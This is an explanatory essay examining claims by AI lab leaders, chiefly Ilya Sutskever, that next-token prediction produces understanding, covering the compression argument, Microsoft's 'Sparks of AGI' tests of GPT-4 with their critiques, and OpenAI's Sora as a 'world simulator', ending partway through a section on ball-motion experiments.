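# AI lab leaders' claims that predicting the next token produces an understanding of the world

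## What Sutskever claimed and how the argument runs

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that reads and writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the model mainly by having it guess the next token in text that people wrote, trillions of times over. Some leaders of AI laboratories say this training produces more than fluent imitation, because a system has to understand the world that the text is about to predict the text very well.

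Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, made the best-known case for this view in interviews and talks in 2022 and 2023. Others made related claims. Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI presented its video model Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulators of the physical world. Linguists, cognitive scientists and other AI researchers have disputed that good prediction implies understanding, and some experimenters have tested the idea on small models whose training data describes a world the experimenters fully control.

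### Learning to predict

Given the words "The cat sat on the", a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% for "mat", 10% for "sofa" and almost zero for "of". The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, about 10 bits for one in a thousand, and zero for 100%. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes all the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Training aims only to lower the average loss over all the tokens, and includes no separate instruction about grammar, cats or furniture.

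This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues the text it receives as some document on the internet might, which does not make it a useful assistant. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* explains that ChatGPT's scores came from human preferences. Testers picked the better of two answers, a second network learned to predict their choices, and that network then graded the language model. Developers also scored later systems on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Sutskever's claims are about pretraining, but current models' abilities result from both stages, which makes these models hard to use as evidence for his claims.

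The dispute is largely over whether low loss requires a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes that the system uses to predict or act. Suppose that in a story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes looking for them forty pages later. A reader who has kept track of the keys expects the word "drawer". A reader who hasn't might guess "pocket" or "bag", because those words often appear near "keys". In most sentences, the two readers would predict about equally well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The New Atlantis, thinks language models are like the second reader and concludes that they understand nothing.

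### The claims and their settings

Sutskever was already making the argument in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast episode, he called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept" that nobody can measure directly, whereas anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word. He repeated the argument to a Stanford audience in April 2023, saying "We want understanding, but we can optimize prediction" in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He described prediction as the way to "operationalize" understanding, meaning that it serves as a measurable proxy. The measurement claim is that the lower a model's prediction error, the more it understands.

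He went further in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarizes the conversation, and Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes it in full. Sutskever said that to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though on the surface it learns only the correlations. He called text "a projection of the world". A projection is something like a shadow, which loses a dimension, but a person with enough shadows of an object can work out its shape. On this account, the network's representation includes people's hopes, motivations and dealings with one another, and it becomes more detailed as the network's predictions improve. This is the representation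 claim, that lowering the loss forces a model to represent whatever produced the text.

The same spring Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, asked Sutskever whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever surpass them. Sutskever began with the most quoted version of the representation claim, saying that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that people act because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a good enough predictor can deduce these from what people write. He then claimed that such a model, if asked what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, should be able to work out the answer even if no such person exists. This extrapolation claim doesn't follow from the representation claim alone, because a model might represent ordinary people faithfully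 and still have no way to combine what it represents into somebody abler than all of them.

Sutskever hedged his claims more than the short quotations suggest. His statement to Patel is about predicting the next token "well enough", which leaves open how well that is and whether any existing model does it. The extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Patel asked what the reason would be if language models had created little economic value by 2030, and Sutskever named reliability, because people would still have to double-check every answer. He told Huang that the networks already had many capabilities but did not exercise them dependably, and that they sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently. At Stanford he added that people learn far more from far less. A student needs about two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises to get going in calculus,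 while a network needs many more books.

### The compression argument

All of this is intuition, but in August 2023 Sutskever offered something closer to a theory in a talk at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he could not discuss OpenAI's current work, so he went back to an idea from 2016.

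Sutskever wanted to explain why pretraining a model to predict the next token makes it better at other tasks. When every training example comes with its right answer, a short proof shows that a network that makes few errors in training, and has fewer degrees of freedom than it has examples, will also make few errors on new examples from the same source. Pretraining has no such guarantee. Developers lower the loss on next-token prediction and find that the model has become better at the tasks they cared about, such as translation or arithmetic.

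The argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text can also compress it. Compression saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If the model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for it is −log₂ p bits long, which is also the model's loss on that token. The model's total loss on a file is therefore the size to which it can compress the file, not counting the size of the model itself.

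Now take two files, X and Y, and write C(X) for the size of X after compression. A good compressor should do at least as well on the two files joined together as on each apart:

C(XY) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

A good compressor should be able to shrink two files, X and Y, together to no more than the sum of their separate compressed sizes. At worst it can compress each one separately, and if they are connected, it can use patterns from X to shorten Y. Sutskever's example was text in two languages. If a simple rule turns one text into the other, a good enough compressor will find the rule and use it. The space saved by compressing the files together therefore measures the structure they share. Suppose X is the text of the internet and Y is a set of exam questions with their answers. To use invented numbers, X alone shrinks to 900 megabytes, Y alone to 10, and the two together to 904. Then 6 of Y's 10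 megabytes were in effect already in X, and a model that has absorbed X already has some of what it needs to answer the exam.

The theoretical limit on how much of this shared structure anyone could extract is set by the Kolmogorov complexity of a file, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No other compressor can beat that limit by more than a fixed amount, because its decompression software and its compressed version of the file together make a program that prints the file. Someone with this ideal compressor could, in Sutskever's phrase, sleep soundly at night, knowing that nobody else had got more help out of X. If X is random noise, though, it shares nothing with Y, and there is no help to get.

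The ideal compressor is not computable, because finding the shortest program would mean searching through all programs, including those that never halt. Sutskever argued that neural networks offer a practical version of this search, since a network is a small computer and training searches through the programs it can run. He proposed that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

His evidence came from images. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a GPT-style model to predict the next pixel of a picture. As its predictions improved, so did the results of a probe, a simple model that was used to identify what the picture showed from the larger model's internal activity. The method reached 99% accuracy on a standard set of small images after OpenAI trained the whole model further on labelled examples, but it fell somewhat short of the best rivals on a larger, harder set. He chose images because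 language was a poor test of the theory. He conceded that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without compression. They learn which text tends to follow which, and a document with a repeating pattern will probably continue it. This is enough to explain how a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The theory also doesn't explain why a simple probe can read the model's representations.

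The argument supports the claim that pretraining helps with other tasks. It gives weaker support to the claim about representation, because the inequality and the Kolmogorov limit are both about file sizes. They imply that whatever X contributes to Y will appear as saved bits, but they don't specify what kind of program saves them. The shortest program for a library of human writing might well contain something like a model of people and places, but a network that compresses the library a few per cent less tightly might use a huge collection of rules of thumb. Sutskever also gave no bound on how closely a network of a given size approximates the ideal.

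### What the culprit's name is worth

Sutskever's favourite example seems to close this gap, because no rule of thumb looks good enough to solve it. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot, the detective gathers everyone in a room and announces that the name of the criminal is... "Predict that word," Sutskever told Huang. To get the word right, the system has to have followed the clues. In the version he gave to Clearer Thinking, he said only that a really good system might narrow it down to two or three names.

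The training loss lets us calculate how much a model gains by predicting the culprit's name. As an illustration with hypothetical figures, suppose there are four suspects. A model that finds them equally likely has a loss of 2 bits on the name, while one that gives the culprit a 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits. Identifying the culprit therefore saves 1.85 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens. If anything, that length is too short, since *DetectiveQA* (2024), a test of reasoning over long texts, uses detective novels of 100,000 to 250,000 words. If the model's average loss is around 2 bits per token, identifying the culprit reduces it by roughly one part in 100,000. The model gains much more from learning routine patterns. If the detective's surname occurs 500 times and the model learns to save a tenth of a bit each time, it saves 50 bits, 27 times as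 much as it saves by identifying the culprit.

This somewhat understates the value of reasoning. A model that suspected the right person early on would also predict that person's evasions and later confession a little better, and the same inference skills would lower its loss on thousands of other documents. Training also acts on individual tokens, so a bad miss on the culprit's name changes the model's parameters about as much as an equally bad miss on any other word. A model can therefore learn to solve mysteries from next-token prediction. The problem is the claim that average loss measures understanding. Two models could have practically the same average loss while only one of them could follow a plot, because the difference would appear only in the third or fourth decimal place.

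The example is most convincing for a perfect predictor, which gives every possible next token its true probability given the text so far. A finite system that did this for any novel anyone might write could not be working from memory, and it is hard to see how it would manage without something that functions like following the story. If the clues left two suspects open, it would divide the probability between them. A trained model has limited size and limited training text, and its training ends well short of the lowest possible loss. Many different sets of habits would give it nearly the same loss. Which set it learns depends partly on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when its data leave several rules possible. For detective novels, the habits might include picking the least likely suspect. Whether an actual model follows the plot or relies on genre conventions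 has to be tested.

*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested models on this example, using mystery novels and stories old enough to be in the public domain. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right culprit 82.7% of the time, but the training data very probably included these books and summaries of them, so the models may have remembered some answers. Gupta therefore changed the characters' names. Accuracy dropped noticeably when all the names in a story were swapped, as expected if the models relied partly on memory. But it rose again when the new names were those of film stars or Harry Potter characters, which is harder to explain by memory. The models also answered after reading the story, so they may sometimes have found the solution in the text instead of deducing it.

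*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using an adapted detective board game. Models and people received the evidence for each case bit by bit and answered questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. These results suggest that language models can do detective work, at least on cases of 1,900 to 4,000 words, though they did worse on the longer ones. But about half of the rise was a jump that came with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Good prediction may underlie the models' skill, but this evidence suggests that a fair part of it came from something else.

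### Form, meaning and experience

*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. It argues that no system can learn meaning from form alone. Form is the marks on the page, and meaning is the link between those marks and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two stranded islanders and learns to continue their conversation convincingly. Then one islander, facing a bear, asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't offer any useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

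Sutskever treats such cases as a matter of quantity. When Huang asked what images add to text, he used the example of colour, the standard case of something one has to see. Text-only networks that have never received "a single photon" still place red closer to orange than to blue. He said that visual facts get into text, but slowly. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs sight as well, but a network trained on trillions of words can make up for much of what it misses by not seeing. He allowed that vision also teaches things that text does not capture, and he described the relation between the two sources as an exchange rate.

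Bender and Koller could accept the colour result without giving up their position. It shows that the relations among colours can be recovered from text, but they would still regard a map of which colour words are close to each other as only form. For the representation claim, that map is most of what matters, because prediction depends on it. Much of the disagreement is about how much the word "understanding" should include.

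Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, disputes the representation claim itself. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel suggested that a model would have to build a world model to emulate the text of the internet. Sutton disagreed with nearly all of this. He argued that mimicking people, who have a model of the world, is different from having one. A world model would predict what will happen, while language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model in use is never surprised by a reply in Sutton's sense, because its adjustable numbers don't change in response. Patel asked whether next-token prediction was already a process of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, the thing the model ought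 to say, rather than the world's response to an action.

The contrast is less sharp than Sutton makes it. A great deal of text records what happened, including laboratory notes, match reports and the output of computer programs. Predicting the next line of such a record means predicting an outcome, even if a person wrote it down. Sutton is right, though, that pretraining never includes the outcomes of the model's own actions.

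About a week later, Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) gave a fuller reply. It treats imitation as a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward is the accuracy of the guess. Patel grants that the model is learning what a human was likely to say, but what matters to him is whether this gives it a base for learning from ground truth. He thinks it plainly does, because pretrained models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how to achieve that by reinforcement learning from scratch. He considers it "a semantic debate" whether to call the starting point a world model or just a model of humans. Sutton had already responded to the mathematical example, saying that working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas the physical world has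 to be learned from what it does.

Patel's reply defends pretraining but claims less for it than Sutskever did. Sutskever had said that accurate prediction amounts to understanding the reality behind the text. In Patel's essay, prediction provides the raw material, and contact with right and wrong answers supplies the rest. Patel also asserts that language models are "clearly developing a deep representation of the world", and his evidence is mostly how well they have taught him biology and history. His summary of Sutton's position includes a thought experiment about extrapolation, in which a language model trained on everything written up to 1900 would probably not have come up with relativity. Sutton has since estimated that such models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

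By November 2025 Sutskever, who now ran his own company, was also stressing the shortcomings of pretraining. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, their second interview. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He compared models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He thought part of the cause might be that developers aim reinforcement learning too closely at the tests the public judges them by.

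Sutskever did not take back the representation claim, and he still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". His extrapolation claim is harder to defend. In 2023 he had expected a good enough predictor to work out how a person wiser than anyone in its data would behave, which requires far more generalisation than fixing one bug without bringing back another.

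## Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" tests of GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long report on their experiments with an early version of the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can handle most intellectual tasks as well as people. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

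Microsoft's researchers studied GPT-4 from outside, by typing in requests and judging the answers. Their results bear on Sutskever's claim only because OpenAI made GPT-4 mainly by training it to predict the next token. If a next-token predictor does things that seem to need a world model, that is evidence for the claim, unless something else explains its success.

### Why the researchers improvised

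The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, ran a machine learning group at Microsoft Research. Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, and Bubeck has since gone to work there, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. The team had a stake in the result, but some of its members started out as sceptics. In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio show This American Life, they described getting access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 on condition that they kept it secret. One of them, the mathematician Ronen Eldan, expected GPT-4 to be bluffing. He compared language models to his wife, a psychologist, who once passed for a mathematician by mentioning a "Johnson graph" to a professor. Long mathematical conversations with GPT-4 gradually eased his doubts. Even then he hesitated to call it "intelligent", and said instead that it could do what an intelligent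 person can.

In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck explained why he distrusted standard benchmarks. He didn't know what text OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so it might have included the test questions. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench tests to help detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also distrusted exams written for people, because they take human abilities for granted. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website offering mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, but those interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 wouldn't. The team therefore made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online.

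### Eggs, a unicorn and a cat

In one task, the team asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would be stable. The answer from ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, was to balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the book flat, arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and add the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upwards on the bottle cap. GPT-4 could have produced this answer by representing the objects' shapes and how nine eggs share a load, or by drawing on similar text it was trained on. Plenty of text recommends putting wide, flat things at the bottom, and the classroom demonstration in which eggs hold up a pile of books is very likely in the training data too. The team also relied on its own judgment to mark the answers. Bubeck called GPT-4's solution "absolutely the right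 answer", although loose eggs on a book tend to roll.

Bubeck was convinced when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams by typing out shapes and coordinates. It wrote code for a crude but recognisable animal with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a yellow triangle for a horn. He was sure that nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online, but he may have been wrong. Roland, in a blog post attacking the paper, cites the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell's observation that the internet has plenty of TikZ drawings of fantasy animals, and GPT-4 could have adapted one of those.

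The follow-up test is more informative. The team deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn. GPT-4 put it on the head. Memory of a finished drawing would not have been enough, because the head had moved and the model had to work out from the code which shape it was. Roland objects that correcting drawing code is no different in kind from correcting a badly formed sentence. This seems to overlook that code can run perfectly well with the horn on the tail. Still, a simple rule such as "put a triangle above the smaller oval" might have been enough. Roland's stronger objection is that the team never defined what the test measured and did not quantify the result.

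Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle about beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When they return, where does each of them think the cat is? GPT-4 answered that John would think it was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat would also think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they weren't sentient. Psychologists call the ability to keep track of what others believe "theory of mind", and they have given children such puzzles since the 1980s. A model that represented each man's knowledge would solve the puzzle, but so might one trained on many versions of it.

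### What GPT-4 could not do

The team also reported basic failures. GPT-4 played noughts and crosses very badly, made mistakes in simple sums, and confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. It remembered nothing from one session to the next.

GPT-4's failures at planning are more informative about next-token prediction. In Bubeck's example, it had to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the total changed in a certain way. A person would try a few digits and see what happens, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random. Its mistake was then part of the text it was continuing, so it went on to justify the mistake. It did much better at arithmetic when the prompt told it to write out every intermediate step, which let it use the page as scratch paper. On sums of two products, such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, this raised its accuracy to 100% with numbers up to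 40 and 90% with numbers up to 200.

The Microsoft team blamed the planning failures on the way GPT-4 produces one token after another without going back, and said AI might have to move beyond next-word prediction. In the interview, Bubeck thought prediction might be a fine way for a model to acquire intelligence during training, but too limiting when the model is generating text.

Bubeck's view of training was close to Sutskever's. He suggested that, because the text was so varied, "the only latent structure that unifies all of this data is intelligence". He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" but a reasonable hypothesis. GPT-4's answers could hardly test it, but he described a comparison from his group's research that comes closer. One network trained on systems of linear equations with three variables, and another trained on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Only the second could also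 solve systems with four or five variables. Bubeck explained this by saying that varied data forces a network to find more general principles. The result fits Sutskever's idea that one body of text can help with another, though it doesn't show what rule the second network had found.

### Secret data and altered puzzles

Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". His main complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training text, so outsiders could not check whether it contained the answers. He added, citing the computer scientist Ernie Davis, that OpenAI had begun to feed users' experiments back into training, so a question that was new when first asked might later be in the training data. He also thought the conclusion was too vague to test, and asked whether a calculator could count as an early yet incomplete AGI by the same standard.

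The moved horn is a partial answer to the first complaint. Bubeck's answer to the second was weaker. He said that intelligence is hard to define but that "we recognize it when we see it", which isn't a test. AGI is still loosely defined, and Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had to choose a definition before calling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI.

One way to detect memorization without seeing the training text is to change a familiar puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. A critic who posts as twitskeptic did this to a riddle from the paper about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river. In the original, the chicken has to cross first because the fox won't eat the corn. If a cow replaces the fox, the corn has to cross first. GPT-4 left the cow alone with the corn, as the standard solution would. Such tests need careful wording. Commenters could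 not agree on another altered question because it mentioned "corns", which can also mean a foot ailment.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, applied the method more carefully. He tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, so his results aren't direct evidence against the Microsoft paper. In the original puzzle, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. On a related question about what Sam loved eating, an extra space in the prompt flipped the answer.

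Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, the natural conclusion is that it never learned to multiply.

GPT-4 did overcome at least one of the difficulties Ullman had raised. Lee's cat puzzle is nearly the same as Ullman's variant in which Mark moves the cat himself. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was still in the basket. Ullman had expected better models to pass his variants, and he declined to supply a systematic set because developers could train on it. A model that passed might have learned to cover more cases without learning the principle. That worry is fair, but it means that no list of right answers could satisfy him, which is one reason to look inside models.

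The failures may also be narrower than they seem. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container puzzle a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because the models don't infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could fail to make that inference and still keep track of beliefs. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on a large collection of false-belief tasks, but that many of the tasks were probably in its training data and that large models did not always succeed on reworded versions of a related test.

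### Errors that follow probability

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, set out to predict where GPT-4 would fail. "Autoregression" here means next-word prediction. They reasoned that a model trained this way should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode any message, whether or not it makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" It also did better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts that are no more complex. It decoded one message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we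 are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

McCoy and colleagues explained this with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output satisfies

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how likely the output is as a piece of text. Only one output fits a cipher, so the second factor should make no difference. But if the model has only a rough grasp of the cipher, several outputs will seem to fit. Suppose the true decoding fits ten times better than a fluent near miss, while the near miss is a hundred times likelier as English. The near miss then wins by ten to one. (These figures are invented, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the model literally does this calculation.)

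GPT-4 had not fully mastered the cipher, but it may have had a partial grasp of it. People reading bad handwriting also rely on what the writer probably meant. McCoy and colleagues say only that unlikely cases are harder for the models, and they acknowledge that better prompting can raise accuracy substantially.

The team repeated some of the tests on o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 scored higher than GPT-4 but still decoded 92% of the most likely messages and only 47% of the least likely. The lower figure was about what GPT-4 had managed with ordinary sentences. o1 coped better with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters, 99.9% against 100%, though it used far more tokens to do so. o1's reinforcement learning seems to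 have repaired much of the weakness while leaving traces of pretraining. The comparison is suggestive but not a clean before-and-after test, because o1 and GPT-4 are different models and OpenAI has not published exactly how it made o1.

### What the models of 2026 add

In 2023 a veteran AI researcher told This American Life that next-word prediction would stop improving at some point, perhaps not much beyond GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities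 are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Bubeck had named the discovery of new mathematics as a threshold that GPT-4 was not crossing, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model has helped solve long-open problems. But developers did not rely on next-word prediction alone, so the researcher's forecast about it remains largely untested. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

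The new models still have weak spots. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of benchmarks. In an earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that benchmarks can mislead because they often consist of tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Marcus's worry about GPT-4 therefore applies to newer models too.

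The uneven pattern of recent progress suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to it. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. If better prediction alone had produced the recent gains, they would be less likely to be concentrated in checkable tasks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because tasks that need judgment may be harder, and reinforcement learning may also bring out abilities that pretraining had already produced. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks they could show were absent from its training data.

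## OpenAI's description of Sora as a world simulator

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video up to a minute long. The company published sample clips and a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). The title extends Sutskever's idea from text to video, implying that a model trained on enough footage may learn how the filmed world works. Video is in one way a better test of this idea than text, because anyone can compare what happens on screen with what happens in the real world.

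### Recovering video from noise

Sora is a diffusion model, which learns to recover clean data from noisy data rather than to predict the next token. OpenAI trained a separate network to compress video into a smaller array of numbers, then cut the array into "spacetime patches", each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. The patches serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. Sora processes them with a transformer, the type of network used in GPT models.

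During training, a program adds random noise to the patches and Sora has to work out what they looked like before. In the standard version of the method, a noisy patch is

x_noisy = a·x + b·ε

where x is the clean patch, ε is random noise, and a and b set the mixture. The loss is the squared difference between x and the model's guess. When there is little noise, the model can repair a patch mostly from what is still visible. When there is a lot, it has to rely on the caption and on what it has learned about how scenes look and move. To make a new video, Sora starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, and another network turns the result back into pixels.

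Sutskever's general idea can still apply to this kind of training, and so can some of the compression argument, since a diffusion model's error can be converted into an upper limit on the bits needed to store the video. But a language model has to continue a story without seeing the end, while Sora works on many frames together. OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, says that this "foresight of many frames at a time" helps the model keep a subject the same while the subject is out of view. Sora could also extend a clip backwards, producing three different beginnings that led to the same ending. If a dog walks behind a pillar and comes out looking the same, Sora may have kept track of the hidden dog, or it may only have made the earlier and later frames agree.

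### The claim and the clips

OpenAI's central claim was that scaling up video models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". This is a forecast about later models and is more cautious than the report's title. On the launch page, OpenAI made the bolder claim that Sora understands both what a user has asked for and "how those things exist in the physical world".

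In the clips OpenAI offered as evidence, people and objects shifted as they would in three-dimensional space when the camera moved. Objects often, though not always, persisted when they were hidden or left the frame. A painter's brush strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. When the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora produced what looked like footage of the game, moving the player and drawing the surroundings. OpenAI had built in no explicit assumptions about objects or 3D space, and it called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

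The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* took the Minecraft clips as a sign that Sora could generate interactive worlds. In OpenAI's description, however, Sora itself controlled the player. A simulator normally lets someone try an action and see what follows, and none of the published examples did that. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes a similar contrast, tying the older kind of world model to an agent that can practise in it before acting in the real world.

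OpenAI acknowledged many failures. Sora got shattering glass wrong, food did not always change when somebody ate it, objects appeared from nowhere, and long clips became incoherent. Even the demonstrations OpenAI chose had errors. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* points out that in a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup, the rim of the cup leaves the frame and later rises out of the waves.

OpenAI withheld details of the model and how it was built, so outsiders could not check whether scale alone explained the results. It also did not discuss the training data. The Decoder reported speculation, including from Nvidia's Jim Fan, that some of the training footage came from a game engine, the software that draws scenes in video games. One clue was a car whose dust trailed only behind it, as dust does in games. If the speculation was right, Sora still learned its 3D consistency, but partly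 from software that programmers had designed to be consistent.

### Whether to predict pixels

Some critics objected to the word "simulator". Cybernetic Forests' *Sora*, a set of notes on the report, says the report's title is about as accurate as calling cinema a world simulator. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the method, arguing that generating pixels is a wasteful way to model the world because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and doesn't matter for deciding what to do. A driver needs to know that a tree will stay where it is, but not how each leaf will move.

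LeCun accepted learning by prediction but disagreed with OpenAI about what a model should predict. His alternative, V-JEPA, which Meta showed on the day OpenAI unveiled Sora, also learns by predicting missing parts of videos. *A Survey* (2025) describes its aim as learning abstract representations of what the videos show.

Gary Marcus argued that Sora's physical errors could not have come from its training data, since real footage doesn't show animals or objects popping into existence, and that the fault must lie in how the system puts a scene together. This is a reasonable inference, although in edited footage new things do suddenly appear when there is a cut.

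The AI researcher François Chollet granted that a video model contains some model of physics. He asked whether that model of physics was accurate, and whether it would hold in situations that were more than a blend of the training examples. A model can fit a lot of data and still be unreliable in situations unlike that data.

Sora's developers defended it mainly by citing what it had already learned and what it might gain from more scale. "It learns about 3D geometry and consistency," one of its researchers said, according to Futurism's *Blue Pilled*. The team compared Sora to GPT-1, OpenAI's early language model, and The Decoder reported that they expected new abilities to emerge as it grew. The comparison has some force, because GPT-1's weaknesses were a poor guide to GPT-4. But Chollet's question remains open, because a larger model trained on more video might improve only at situations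 like those it has seen.

### Balls that change direction

Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this directly in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They wrote a simulator to generate videos of simple two-dimensional scenes, so they knew exactly which laws governed every video. They used these videos to train diffusion models that followed Sora's general design.

In the simplest scene, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. Given the first three frames, the model generated the rest, and a program measured the ball's speed in the generated frames. When the ball's speed and size were within the range used in training, the best model's average error was 0.012 in the simulator's units. The measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos, so the model could hardly have scored better. When speed and size were outside that range, the error was 0.427, more than 35 times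 as large.

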